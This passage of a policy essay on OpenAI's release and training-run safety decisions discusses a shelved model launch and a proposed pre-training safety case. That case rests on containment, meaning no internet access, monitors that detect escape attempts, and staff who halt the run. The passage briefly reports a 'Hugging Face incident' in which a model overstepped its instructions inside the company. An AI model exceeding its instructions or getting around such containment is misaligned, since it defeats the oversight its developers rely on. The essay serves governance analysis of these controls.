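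It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group or leadership drew it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that the internal Safeguards Report informed both the group's recommendation and leadership's decision, but it did not describe the discussion. If the group recommended against GPT-6.1 Astra and leadership agreed, the procedure worked as written. If leadership acted first, for instance because of the summer's incidents, the decision shows caution but is little evidence of the group's influence.

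The reported decision is still important evidence against the common criticism that "sufficiently minimize" never forces a company to withhold a model. OpenAI apparently gave up a planned launch because of its own test results, though it gave up less than it might have because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

Shelving a public release also addresses only part of the danger, because it doesn't prevent a model from overstepping its instructions inside the company, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

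### A safety case before training

In September OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before a frontier training run. The proposal addresses a weakness that became clear over the summer. Most of the evidence for a deployment decision arrives when a model is finished, but a model that can hack may be dangerous during training and testing.

A safety case for training has to differ from the misuse case described earlier, because there is no finished model to attack. The developer would have to forecast what the model might be able to do and argue that the run would be safe even if the forecast were too low. Most of the argument would concern containment. For example, the developer might claim that the model could not reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that staff would stop the run in time. Red-teamers could test each claim beforehand by using an existing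 model to attack the training environment.

The forecast is the weakest part of a case written before training. OpenAI said in its August announcement that its concern about Astra came from evaluations from "the past few days", so such a case might have assumed a less capable model. To stay current during the run, the case would need to set checkpoints in advance, naming the abilities at which training must pause until someone has revised the argument.

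Stopping at this stage should be easier, since the company has not yet spent the money on training or promised customers a product. But who reviews the decision matters as much as it does before a release. OpenAI held its large training run until new safety and security requirements were in place, which is close to what a safety case would require. It announced on 1 September that the run had restarted four days earlier, so nobody outside the company could have objected before training resumed. It described the requirements in general terms but did not publish the evidence that they had been met.
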